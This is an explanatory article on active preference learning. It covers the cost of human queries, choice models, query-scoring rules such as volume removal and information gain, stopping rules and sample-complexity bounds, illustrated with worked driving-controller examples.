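# Active Learning of Human Preferences When Each Answer Is Costly

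## Why answers from people are scarce and what one answer teaches

Active learning of human preferences is the part of machine learning in which an algorithm finds out what a person wants by asking questions, choosing each one based on the answers it already has. The person who answers is the respondent, each question is a query, and the algorithm is the learner. Statisticians, decision theorists and roboticists developed most of the methods, and researchers now also use them to train language models. In all of these fields, answers from people are harder to get than computation.

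*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car maker choosing one controller, a program that steers the car, from a set of candidates. The maker can measure each controller's travel time in simulation, but it has to ask drivers and passengers about comfort and perceived safety, because nobody has a formula for whether a gap in traffic feels too tight. The goal is to use as few human trials as possible to find the best controller that people would accept.

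Asking a person to compare every pair of options is impractical even for a modest set. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) gives the number of queries per respondent as n(n − 1)/2 for n texts, and the same formula applies to controllers. For 200 controllers, that is 19,900 comparisons. If each comparison requires two five-minute drives, a single passenger would need more than 3,300 hours.

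### What a query costs

Most published prices for human preferences come from language-model training, where companies buy pairwise comparisons in bulk, with workers picking the better of two responses. As of 2026, according to Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one human preference costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while the same judgement from a language model costs less than a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30 per human sample, the low end of an estimate of $1.30 to $1.55 that comes from dividing a 2022 project's crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 by the number of samples. That estimate covers only labour. Buyers pay for much else, and they cannot buy one answer at a time. Lambert puts a smaller commercial contract at roughly $500,000 and expects the buyer to discard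 a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

Time varies even more than price, and annotators seem to spend most of it taking in the options rather than choosing between them. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators who compared two long responses to a deliberately hard question. Each comparison took 419 seconds on average, or eight to nine comparisons an hour. Short stories are nearly as slow. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators took a median of 5.2 minutes per pair, with personal medians from 108 to 418 seconds. Music is faster, and listeners in *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) played each of the two clips in a comparison for a median of 13.5 seconds. But a passenger comparing two drives cannot skim them, so the comparison takes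 at least as long as the parts of the drives that matter.

Long sessions also tire people, which affects the quality of their answers as well as the effort each one takes. The annotators in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) had to read code and judge pairs of responses on seven dimensions, from the viewpoint of another user. They called the work "exhaustive", and several admitted to skimming the longest responses and relying on rules of thumb. Agreement between annotators averaged 94 percent on the original prompts and 40 percent on longer, personalised ones. The 40 percent figure is based on few comparisons and has a spread of 43 points, and the personalised prompts were harder in ways other than length, so fatigue is only one possible cause of the difference. Fatigue isn't inevitable either, as the fastest of the seven story readers kept a steady pace throughout.

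The wait between queries also limits how many answers a learner can collect. A learner that picks one query at a time has to solve an optimisation problem after every answer while the respondent waits. For robotics, the Stanford AI Lab describes computing ten queries at once, which cut the average computing time per query by a factor of 15 to 50 in simulated tasks. However, the queries in a batch can overlap, since the learner picks all ten before receiving any of the answers. The wait is far longer in commercial data collection. Lambert describes weekly deliveries over about six weeks, which allow only a handful of rounds in which to adjust the queries.

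Finally, a query can cause harm, because someone may have to experience a bad option to answer it. Lindner and colleagues avoid this by testing controllers only in simulation, where an unsafe one hurts nobody, and by requiring only the final installed controller to be safe. This is not always possible. For example, in the leg exoskeleton experiments in Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), the respondent wears the device being judged.

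A language model can supply preference answers at a hundredth of the price of asking people, and for some purposes this works well. Banerjee and colleagues trained three small language models on equal dollar amounts of human and machine-made preference data, and the human data did not win at any matched budget. On helpfulness, it caught up only with $13,000 of data, and only for two of the three models. On summarisation, it never caught up. Another language model did the scoring, which might favour machine-made data. But a program's answers reflect the program's preferences. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has much noise and little bias, and machine-made data the reverse. For how a ride feels, a program standing in for passengers can be no better than the passengers' answers used to build it.

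### The loop

Nearly every method in the field follows the same cycle. The learner starts with a belief, meaning a probability for each set of preferences the respondent might have. It chooses a query, and the respondent answers. The learner then raises the probability of the preferences under which that answer was likely and lowers the probability of the others. The cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends the session.

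The stopping rule may be a fixed budget or a test of whether further answers could still change the decision. The test is usually more sensible. If the belief still covers a dozen kinds of passenger, but all of them would be happiest with the same controller, the maker can stop without knowing which kind the passenger is. Methods differ most in how they choose queries. Random selection draws them by chance from a pool. Active selection scores each candidate query by how much its answer would help, then asks the one with the highest score. Active selection has to beat random selection, which is a stronger baseline than it sounds because it computes no scores and assumes nothing about the respondent.

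The loop predates its present uses. Lambert's *Lecture 8* recounts that Ramsey in 1931 and von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1947 showed how to represent a person's preferences by numbers called utilities, provided that the preferences obey certain axioms. Their theory did not explain how to obtain these numbers from a real person without an impractically long interview. *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) proposed starting with a probability distribution over the person's utilities, asking at each step the question worth most to the decision, and stopping once the expected loss from deciding immediately fell below a threshold. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) treated the whole interview as one sequential decision problem in which the person's utilities are the hidden state. A question could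 then be worth asking because it made a later question more useful, and its cost was weighed against the improvement in the final decision.

### From preferences to answers

To update a belief, the learner needs two assumptions: what preferences look like, and how they turn into answers.

For the first, the usual choice is a reward function, a rule that gives each behaviour a number, higher for behaviour that the respondent wants more. In driving work the learner typically measures a few features of a drive, such as its speed, its alignment with the lane and its distance to the nearest car, and adds them up with weights:

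$$R(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots + w_d\phi_d(\xi)$$

Here ξ is the drive, each φ is a feature and each w is the weight on that feature. The features are known, and the learner has to find the weights. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use the same linear form for the reward of a language model's response in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. Their features are the model's internal numbers, and a mid-sized model has 4,096 of these features, compared with the handful that describe a drive.

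The second assumption is the choice model. People make mistakes, and they make more of them when two options are close. Bradley and Terry published the standard formula for this in 1952. The probability that the respondent picks drive A over drive B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

If the two drives have equal rewards, the person is equally likely to choose either. If drive A's reward is higher by 2.2, the person chooses it with probability 0.90, and if it is higher by 4.4, with probability 0.99. Many papers call this the logistic choice model because the probability is a logistic function of the difference in rewards.

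The formula contains only the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to the reward of every drive changes no answer. Liu and colleagues point out that a learner can therefore recover rewards only relative to one another. For the same reason, when two drives score equally on a feature, the feature cancels and the answer carries no information about its weight. A maker who wants to know how much passengers care about lane-keeping has to show them drives that differ in lane-keeping.

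The size of the weights matters as well. Doubling all of them leaves the order of the drives unchanged but describes a respondent who errs less often. From answers alone, the learner cannot tell whether a person with small weights cares little about the differences between drives or answers carelessly.

### One answer, worked through

Suppose the maker shows a passenger two drives that are identical except that the first leaves one unit more space to the car ahead and the second is one unit faster. The maker considers three kinds of passenger equally likely. A cautious passenger puts a weight of 2.2 on space and 0 on speed, a balanced one puts 1.1 on each, and a hurried one puts 0 on space and 2.2 on speed. The first drive's reward minus the second's is then 2.2, 0 and −2.2 for the three passengers, so by the Bradley-Terry formula they would choose the first drive with probability 0.9, 0.5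 and 0.1.

The passenger says "first". By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each type's starting probability of one third by the probability that a passenger of that type would say "first". This gives 0.300 for cautious, 0.167 for balanced and 0.033 for hurried. These add up to 0.5, the probability the learner had given to hearing "first". Dividing each by 0.5 makes them sum to one, so the new probabilities are 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. The probability of balanced has not changed because a balanced passenger would say "first" with probability 0.5, the same as the learner's overall prediction.

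We can measure how much the learner found out by how far the answer reduced its uncertainty. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the possibilities, in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit. The uncertainty among three equally likely passengers is 1.58 bits, and 1.23 bits remain after the answer, so the learner has gained 0.35 bits. The answer "second" would have given mirror-image probabilities and the same gain.

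The answer to a pairwise comparison has only two possible values, so it can remove at most one bit of uncertainty about the passenger on average. A surprising answer may remove more, but the unsurprising answer to the same query then removes less. A query yields the full bit only if both answers are equally likely under the current belief and the respondent never errs. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely sets of weights therefore takes at least ten answers on average, and nearly thirty at 0.35 bits per answer. Because each answer can provide so little information, a query with an obvious answer is almost entirely wasted, which is the main argument for active selection.

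Real answers may well fall further below the ceiling than the example suggests. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared chatbot responses again after three days and chose the same side in 68 percent of 75 repeated comparisons. If each answer, on either day, independently matches the person's settled preference with probability p, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, which gives p = 0.8. An answer that is right 80 percent of the time carries at most 0.28 bits about that preference. This model is crude, because close calls surely flip more often than clear ones and some participants may have changed their minds. Still, three or four answers per bit seems more realistic for subjective text than one.

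### Other ways of asking

A learner can also ask for things other than comparisons. The table below shows the main alternatives for the car maker. The number of different answers a respondent could give determines the values in the last column.

| Query | What the respondent does | Drives to sit through | Most that one answer can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Drives the car as it ought to drive | None, but one to perform | No fixed limit |
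| Rating from 0 to 10 | Gives one drive a number | 1 | 3.5 bits |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two | 2 | 1 bit |
| Ranking of four | Puts four drives in order | 4 | 4.6 bits |
| Yes/no judgement | Accepts or rejects one drive | 1 | 1 bit |

By these numbers, the pairwise comparison gives the least information per drive in the table, at half a bit. It is popular because people can make such comparisons reliably.

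Demonstrations are informative because the learner sees what the person does at every moment, but the person has to be good at the task. The usual obstacles, according to Bıyık, are awkward remote control, the number of robot joints to manage at once, and limited human attention. Someone who prefers a smooth ride may drive jerkily, and a learner that takes the demonstration at face value will infer that the person prefers a jerky ride. Similarly, for text, Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

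People can give ratings without being skilled at the task, but they need to apply a consistent scale. The Stanford AI Lab doubts that anyone could precisely score a robot's grasp from 0 to 10. If a respondent's 7 in the morning is a 5 after lunch, most of the rating's 3.5 bits are noise. Whether ratings are also slower than comparisons depends on the material. The eight participants in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) took about ten seconds per rating and were not significantly faster at comparisons, presumably because two captions take twice as long to read as one. They still found comparisons more natural and less ambiguous. The same paper cites an art-evaluation task in which a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10.

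Ranking k items implies k(k − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking four drives gives six. These comparisons are not independent, because putting A above B and B above C already puts A above C. Four drives have 24 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most 4.6 bits, compared with six bits for six independent comparisons. The respondent also has to keep all four drives in mind, and the psychological research that the Stanford AI Lab relies on found people reliable only when the number of options is small.

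Yes/no judgements require the least from the passenger, who rides once and says whether the ride was acceptable. The answer depends on where the passenger draws the line. A comparison can't reveal that line, because a passenger can prefer one of two drives even when both are terrifying. Yes/no judgements therefore suit a designer who wants to learn a limit that behaviour must respect rather than a ranking.

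Many language-model projects use a hybrid, a graded scale from "A much better" to "B much better", although Lambert observes that developers commonly reduce the grade to a plain winner before training. The grade can still help filter judgements. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" judgements for its tests because the "slightly better" ones were too inconsistent when repeated.

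The more interesting hybrid takes advantage of the fact that reading takes up most of an annotator's time. CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators compare two responses and also mark the passages they liked or disliked, with reasons. This raised the average time from 419 to 455 seconds, or 9 percent. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite made a new training pair of a worse and a better text. This produced about ten pairs, whereas a plain comparison gives one. CH-Wang and colleagues warn against treating all pairs as equally valuable, and nobody checked that each rewrite was an improvement. Still, the timing suggests that once a passenger has sat through two drives, asking which moments felt unsafe would add little time.

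### Two meanings of robustness

Whatever type of query the learner uses, its estimate depends on assumptions, and calling that estimate "robust" can mean two quite different things.

Learned preferences are robust if they still lead to good behaviour when the task or the surroundings change. Lindner and colleagues imagine a car that has to hold a certain speed in traffic. Later it has to pull over to the right instead, or it meets three vehicles that block the whole road. The passengers' preferences are the same as before, but the maker needs to know whether the rule it learned from them earlier still produces sensible driving in these new conditions.

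Learning is robust to a wrong choice model if it still works when people answer differently from what the learner assumes. Lambert lists ways in which real preferences depart from the theory behind a single reward number: they drift during and after the session, they depend on context and framing, and in complicated cases they can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward function can reproduce cyclic preferences. Statisticians call the learner's model misspecified when none of its settings describes the respondent correctly.

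A learner can have either kind of robustness without the other. Even if a passenger answers consistently and the learner gets the weights exactly right, the car may still drive dangerously at the roadblock. Careless answers can also lead the learner to the wrong rule, even when the right one would work in any situation.

The three passengers show how a wrong choice model misleads a learner. Suppose one answer in five is a coin flip because the passenger is looking at a phone. The true probabilities of "first" are then 0.82, 0.50 and 0.18, and after one answer of "first" the hurried passenger should have a probability of 0.12. A learner that does not account for the random answers calculates 0.07, a small error. After five answers to similar queries, all pointing the same way, the correct odds of cautious against hurried are about 2,000 to 1, but the learner calculates 59,000 to 1. An active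 learner also uses this inflated confidence to choose its next queries. It will stop asking the ones that separate cautious passengers from hurried ones, whereas a learner that chooses queries at random would still ask some of them.

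## How a learner scores its possible questions

A learner gives each candidate query a score using a formula called a scoring rule. This rule determines whether the learner keeps asking the queries that separate cautious passengers from hurried ones. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library for this kind of learning, includes five ways of choosing queries. A small example shows that the best-known early rule can score a worthless query above a good one.

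Take the three passengers from before, still equally likely, and suppose that the balanced one also puts a weight of 2.2 on gentle braking. The maker has three queries to choose from:

- Query A is the comparison already worked through, between a drive with more space and a faster one. Both drives brake alike, so the extra weight changes nothing, and the cautious, balanced and hurried passengers choose the first drive with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.
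- Query B plays the same drive twice, so every passenger chooses the first with probability 0.5.
- Query C repeats A, except that the first drive also brakes one unit more gently. The balanced passenger now chooses it with probability 0.9, and the cautious and hurried passengers stay at 0.9 and 0.1.

Query B is plainly useless, because no answer to it could tell the maker anything.

### Volume removal

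Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, scored a query by how much of the belief its answer would remove. Bayes' rule multiplies each share of the belief by the probability of the answer, so until the learner rescales the shares, they add up to less than one. The missing amount is the volume removed. The learner can't know in advance which answer it will hear, so it takes the smaller of the two volumes and looks for the query that makes this smaller volume as large as possible:

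$$\max_{Q}\ \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}_w[1-P(\text{first}\mid Q,w)],\ \ \mathbb{E}_w[1-P(\text{second}\mid Q,w)]\,\big\}$$

Here w stands for the weights, and 𝔼 is the average over the belief. For query C, the average probability of "first" is 0.63. The answer "first" would therefore remove 0.37 of the belief and "second" would remove 0.63, so the score is 0.37. Queries A and B both score 0.50, so the rule ranks B, a question with no content, equal to A and above C.

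This happens because the volume an answer removes equals one minus the probability the learner gave that answer. The score reaches its maximum of one half whenever both answers look equally likely, for whatever reason. In query B, they look equally likely because every passenger would be guessing. The answer "first" cuts each passenger's share from one third to one sixth, and the lost half counts as progress under the rule. Rescaling then returns each share to one third.

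In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that a query with identical options always gets the highest possible score under volume removal. With two options, the score is the smaller of the two answers' average probabilities. These probabilities sum to one, so the score cannot exceed one half, and identical options reach one half exactly.

Yet the rule had worked in a driving simulation, where Sadigh and colleagues' learner approached the right reward function faster than learners that did not choose their queries actively. *Asking Easy Questions* attributes this to the score having many local peaks. The software that searches for the best query usually stops at one of these, and the query it finds there can be quite informative. If that is right, software that was better at finding the highest score would make the learner worse.

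A shortcut in the calculations may also have helped. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) speeds up the sampling of weights by replacing the Bradley-Terry probability of an answer with min(1, eᵈ), where d is the reward of the chosen drive minus the reward of the other. If the drives are identical, d is 0, so both answers get the value 1 and neither removes anything. If the score uses the same shortcut, query B's score drops to 0 while A and C tie at 0.30, which gets rid of the worst of the flaw.

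Volume removal would be a sound rule if respondents never made mistakes. Each answer would eliminate every set of weights that disagreed with it and leave the others untouched, so removing half of the belief would rule out half of the possibilities. The rule goes wrong when people hesitate, because it treats their hesitation as uncertainty the learner could resolve.

### Information gain

Information gain, the expected fall in entropy from one answer, separates the two kinds of uncertainty. It comes from Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with which experiment to run next. Lindley proposed it there in 1956, and MacKay used it in 1992 to choose training data for learning algorithms. Computing it directly is laborious, since the learner has to work out a new belief for each possible answer to each candidate query. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian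 Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided this by using a symmetry: the information that an answer carries about the preferences equals the information that the preferences carry about the answer. The gain can therefore be written as

$$\text{gain}(Q) = H[\text{answer}\mid Q]\; -\; \mathbb{E}_w\, H[\text{answer}\mid Q, w]$$

where H is entropy. The first term is the learner's present uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the learner already knew the preferences, which is the part due to the respondent's own wavering. Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. A query scores well if each possible set of preferences predicts a confident answer but the predictions disagree.

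| Query | Predicted probability of "first" | Entropy of the predicted answer | Average entropy if the passenger's type were known | Information gain | Volume-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: space against speed | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| B: the same drive twice | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C: space and gentle braking against speed | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.37 |

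The answer to B is as unpredictable as the answer to A, but knowing the passenger's type would not make it any more predictable, so the second term cancels the first. The answer to C is slightly easier to predict than the answer to A, which lowers C's score by 0.05 bits relative to A's. However, every type of passenger clearly prefers one of the two drives in C, which raises its score by 0.18 bits.

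Updating the full belief after each possible answer gives the same result. If the answer to query C is "first", the probabilities of the cautious, balanced and hurried passengers become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05. If it is "second", they become 0.09, 0.09 and 0.82. The answer "first" removes 0.34 bits of uncertainty and "second" removes 0.72, so the average, weighted by how likely each answer is, is 0.48 bits.

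The rearranged formula saves a great deal of computation. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues searched for the best query among 500,000 randomly generated candidates. Scoring them all directly would take a million trial updates of the belief before each question. With the rearranged formula, the learner instead draws a sample of possible weights from its current belief and averages over it, as the table averages over three passengers. Volume removal takes about the same amount of computation, so speed is no reason to prefer it.

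Houlsby and colleagues pointed out the same kind of failure in an older method, maximum entropy sampling, six years before Sadigh and colleagues proposed volume removal. Maximum entropy sampling uses only the first term of the formula. Omitting the second term is harmless if every measurement is equally noisy, because that term is then the same for every query. With two-way choices, the noise varies from query to query, and the method keeps choosing queries whose answers are close to a coin flip. For pairwise comparisons, volume removal ranks queries in the same order as maximum entropy sampling, since both scores depend only on how close the predicted probability is to one half.

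The formula also doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum of features. Houlsby and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a model that puts probabilities on whole curves, so the reward could rise with speed up to some point and then fall. They also showed how to leave out quantities that the learner doesn't need to estimate. For example, a maker may not know how careless a particular passenger is, and a learner that treats carelessness as another unknown will use some of its queries to measure it. The learner can instead average over the possible degrees of carelessness and count only the information about the weights. Bıyık and colleagues derived a similar score for their own choice model but found that it took much more computation, so in their tests they let the learner gather information about both the weights and the carelessness.

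### Questions that people can answer

The second term of the formula steers the learner away from questions that are too hard for people. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give the example of a car that has learned only that its owner wants to merge at between 20 and 30 miles per hour. To split this range in half, the learner may ask whether 24.9 or 25.1 would be better. A perfectly accurate respondent would give a full bit of information, but a real passenger cannot feel the difference and has to guess.

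Suppose that passengers prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal. Comparing 21 with 29 splits the range at 25, and so does comparing two speeds that are closer together but have the same midpoint. Only passengers with an ideal near 25 would hesitate between 21 and 29, while more would hesitate over the closer pair. Volume removal gives the two comparisons the same score, but information gain scores 21 against 29 much higher. Information gain therefore favors easy questions without a separate bonus for them, and participants in a user study found the resulting queries easier.

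Another way to handle close calls is to let the respondent answer "about equal". In Bıyık and colleagues' choice model, a passenger who sees the same drive twice picks the first with probability 0.27, the second with probability 0.27, and "about equal" with probability 0.46. Because the three answers aren't equally likely, identical drives no longer rank at the top for volume removal. They still score 0.64 out of a possible 0.67 on the version of the score that averages the volume removed over all answers.

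A learner that uses information gain relies entirely on its choice model to estimate which questions are easy. The Bradley-Terry formula treats a comparison as easy whenever the total rewards are far apart, even though a passenger may struggle to weigh two drives that differ in speed, spacing, braking and lane position all at once. If the learner assigns most of its probability to very large weights, it predicts almost no mistakes, and the second term nearly vanishes for every pair that is not an exact tie. The learner then ranks questions almost as volume removal does, and it may well go back to asking about 24.9 and 25.1.

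### Putting a price on a question

Neither score considers what a query costs the respondent. Bıyık and colleagues add this in *Asking Easy Questions* by giving each query a price and subtracting it from the gain:

$$\max_{Q}\ \big[\text{gain}(Q) - c(Q)\big]$$

The learner scores each question by subtracting its cost from its information gain. It asks the question with the highest score and ends the session when every score is negative. If each question costs the equivalent of 0.4 bits, question A scores −0.05, B scores −0.40 and C scores 0.08, so the learner asks C. After either answer, all three questions have gains below 0.4 bits, so the session ends after one question.

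The price can stand for the respondent's time or for anything else that makes a question unwelcome. Bıyık and colleagues tried a lower price for comparing drives that differed mainly in one feature, because such comparisons are easier to interpret. They used simulations to set the constant in this price so that the learner would stop once three successive measurements of its accuracy were within 0.02 of each other. A maker would find it harder to set a price. It may know that a test ride costs fifty dollars, but it must also decide how many dollars a bit of information is worth, which the score does not determine.

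The learner should stop if and only if the best available difference is negative. *Asking Easy Questions* presents a proof that this rule is optimal, even though it considers only the next question. The proof relies on the fact that answers overlap, so a question asked later adds, on average, no more information than it would now. If every question's cost already exceeds the information it would yield, the same is true of a list of ten questions.

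This reasoning holds only under several conditions. Each answer must depend only on the respondent's preferences and the current query, which fails if a passenger gets tired or tries to stay consistent with earlier answers. The search must find the best query, not just a good one. Each query must also have a fixed cost, and the cost of a session must be the sum of its queries' costs. If most of the cost is getting the passenger to the test track, the first question may not be worth asking on its own, even though a session of twenty would be worthwhile.

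The proof also compares stopping only with lists of queries fixed in advance, whereas a real learner can decide after each answer whether to continue. Suppose that only the cautious and hurried passengers are left, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and that asking query A costs 0.22 bits. The gain is 0.21 bits, so the rule ends the session. But with probability 0.18 the passenger would answer "second", making the two types equally likely, and asking A again would then gain 0.53 bits. A learner that asks once, and asks again only after hearing "second", gains an average of 0.05 bits after subtracting query costs, compared with zero for stopping immediately.

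The claim of optimality is therefore too strong for a learner that adapts to the answers. Such cases could not arise if information gain were adaptively submodular, meaning that no answer could make a later query more valuable than it is now. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that it is not, although they restate the stopping theorem there. The rule is still reasonable, and in this example stopping too early loses little.

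### Learning the reward or finding the best drive

A maker that only has to pick a controller does not need to know the passenger's whole reward function. Suppose there are two controllers, one that drives like the first drive in query C and one that drives like the second. The cautious and balanced passengers both prefer the gentle controller by 2.2 units of reward, and the hurried passenger prefers the fast one by the same margin.

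A query's information gain still includes how well it distinguishes cautious passengers from balanced ones, even though both types would get the same car. After the passenger answers "first" to query C, the probability that they are hurried falls to 0.05, and cautious and balanced are equally likely, at 0.47 each. Query A now has the highest gain, 0.20 bits compared with 0.12 for C, but about 0.14 of those 0.20 bits come from distinguishing cautious from balanced.

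Wilde, Kulić and Smith observe in *Active Preference Learning* (2020) that different weights can lead to similar or even identical best behaviour. They therefore score a query by regret, the reward a person loses by getting something other than the best behaviour. The learner takes two possible sets of weights, plans the best drive for each, and calculates how much a respondent with one set would lose by receiving the drive planned for the other. It then shows the pair of drives with the largest loss. In the example, cautious and hurried passengers would each lose 2.2 by swapping cars, while cautious and balanced passengers would lose nothing. The maximum-regret learner therefore asks query C, which compares the two controllers, and asks it again after the answer "first".

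Tucker and colleagues (2020) used Thompson sampling, which doesn't score questions. The learner draws one set of weights at random from its belief, with more likely weights drawn more often, and plans the best drive for them. It does this twice and asks the respondent to compare the results. At the start of the example, the two draws lead to different controllers with probability 4/9. When they lead to the same controller, the learner needs a way to avoid playing it twice, such as drawing again. After the respondent answers "first" to query C, the draws lead to different controllers only one time in ten, so repeated agreement is also a sign that the learner can stop.

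Under Thompson sampling, each option is the best drive for some plausible passenger, so the respondent rarely has to sit through one that nobody would want. Bıyık and colleagues describe its aim as low regret during questioning, which matters when each query exposes someone to a bad ride. An information-gain learner, by contrast, will compare two terrible drives if the comparison is informative.

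According to *APReL*, both methods make better use of answers than information gain does if the goal is to find the best behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024), however, explains that learning the reward itself is appealing because it directs the respondent's effort to the parts that are still unclear, which helps to avoid hard-to-detect errors later.

Suppose the maker later builds two more controllers, one that leaves a unit more space and one that brakes a unit more gently. The cautious passenger now prefers the extra space by 2.2, and the balanced passenger prefers the gentler braking by 1.1. A learner that has asked only query C cannot tell the two passengers apart, however often it has asked. To choose between the new controllers, it needs to ask the questions it skipped by concentrating on the first decision. A maker with a fixed set of controllers should probably use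 regret, while one that expects new roads or new cars has good reason to ask the extra questions. Information Directed Reward Learning takes a middle course by counting only the information that bears on which behaviour is best.

### One question at a time

All of these methods choose the next query without planning the ones after it. Finding the best sequence of queries, where each query depends on the answers so far, is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Choosing one query at a time is more practical, but it can miss queries that are useful only together.

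For example, after the answer "first" to query C, the maker should install the gentle controller rather than the fast one. If the learner asks C again and the answer is "second", the probability of a hurried passenger rises from 0.05 to 0.33, and the gentle controller is still the better choice. A single answer to query A or B cannot change the decision either. A rule that values each query by how much its answer would improve the decision therefore gives all three a value of zero, and the learner stops. But two answers of "second" in a row would raise the probability of a hurried passenger to 0.82 and make the fast controller the better choice. Boutilier's 2002 formulation takes such pairs into account by planning the whole interview, but it requires much more computation. Information gain partly avoids this problem because it counts the rise from 0.05 to 0.33 as progress even though the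 decision stays the same.

The same limitation explains why the queries in a batch overlap. Doubling C's score gives 0.96 bits for asking it twice, but the true gain is 0.68 bits because the second answer partly repeats the first. A batch of the ten highest-scoring queries is likely to contain near-copies of one question. Bıyık and Sadigh tried several remedies, including one they call successive elimination. The learner starts with a larger set of high-scoring queries, finds the two that are most alike, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats this until the batch is the right size.

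Order also matters when the learner can watch the passenger drive as well as ask questions. Bıyık and colleagues argue in the 2020 paper that the demonstrations should come first, because a demonstration is equally informative whenever the passenger gives it, but the learner can choose a better query after seeing the demonstration. This is certainly right for a single query, since the learner picks the one with the largest gain given what it has just seen. Their theorem extends the claim to a whole series of queries. That extension is less secure, because choosing the best next query at each step does not always produce the best series.

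## Proofs of how many questions are needed

A scoring rule only picks the next query. Results on sample complexity show how many queries a session will take and how likely the final choice is to be wrong. An upper bound is a number of answers after which a particular method returns the correct result with a stated probability, such as 95 percent. A lower bound is a minimum number of answers that every method needs. If the two bounds are close, there is little point in looking for a method that needs fewer answers.

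Lindner and colleagues proved bounds of both kinds for the car maker's choice of a controller.

### The fastest car that people would accept

Lindner and colleagues call the problem constrained linear best-arm identification. "Arm" is a word for an option that comes from the levers of slot machines. The learner has a finite set of options and describes each one by a list x of d features. An option's reward, which for the car maker is a short travel time, is again a weighted sum of features, θᵀx, but this time the learner knows the weights θ. Its discomfort is another weighted sum, φᵀx, and the learner does not know φ. In each query the learner picks an option and hears its discomfort plus a random error. It has to find the most rewarding option whose discomfort is no higher than a limit τ:

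$$x^* = \arg\max_{x\,:\,\phi^\top x\,\le\,\tau}\ \theta^\top x$$

A query here is therefore a noisy rating of one drive, not a pairwise comparison. Yes/no judgements also fit if the probability of a "yes" changes linearly with discomfort. Only the final choice has to respect the limit.

This is easier than sorting every option into acceptable and unacceptable. Suppose the maker has five controllers with these true discomfort levels relative to the limit.

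| Controller | Travel time | Discomfort above (+) or below (−) the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | +0.50 |
| B | 22 minutes | +0.10 |
| C | 23 minutes | −0.10 |
| D | 26 minutes | −0.40 |
| E | 30 minutes | −0.05 |

The right choice is C. Controller E is closest to the limit, so classifying it would take the most queries, but the maker doesn't need the result because E is slower than C either way.

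### A minimum for any method

Let δ be the probability of a wrong choice that the maker will tolerate, and measure discomfort from the limit, so that the limit is zero. Suppose the errors in the answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, or "unit noise". Lindner and colleagues proved that the average number of answers is then at least

$$2\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\ \times\ \max_{x\,:\,\theta^\top x\,\ge\,\theta^\top x^*}\ \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2_{A^{-1}}}{(\phi^\top x)^2}$$

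The numerator is the uncertainty about option x. It depends on how the learner divides its queries among the options, and the matrix A records this division. If the five controllers have no features in common and each gets a fifth of the queries, the numerator is 5 for each. A controller that gets half of the queries has a numerator of 2.

The denominator is the squared distance between the option and the limit. The distance is squared because averaging n answers shrinks the error only by a factor of √n, so an option half as far from the limit needs four times as many answers.

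The maximum covers only the options that are at least as rewarding as the best acceptable one. This restriction comes from the proof, which uses a hypothetical second group of passengers whose weights are as close as possible to the first group's, but for whom a different controller is right. A learner that cannot distinguish the two groups by their answers will choose the wrong controller for one of them. The right choice changes only if C becomes too uncomfortable or a faster controller becomes acceptable. Changing only whether D or E is acceptable would not affect it.

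For the five controllers, the best division of queries gives A, B and C shares in the ratio 4 to 100 to 100, and the fraction is then 204 for all three. With δ = 0.05, the factor in front is 4.2, so any method needs at least about 870 answers on average. Requiring 99 percent certainty instead of 95 would raise this factor to 7.5. Halving the distances of B and C would raise the fraction from 204 to 804, so small margins increase the number of answers needed much more than high confidence does.

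A learner could use this ideal division only if it already knew φ. Lindner and colleagues call such a learner the oracle and use it as a benchmark. They also give an upper bound on the fraction, d/C², where C is the distance from the limit to the nearest option of any kind. For the five controllers, the bound is 5/0.05² = 2,000. The fraction reaches this bound if the options have no features in common, so that an answer about one doesn't help with any other, and all lie equally close to the limit.

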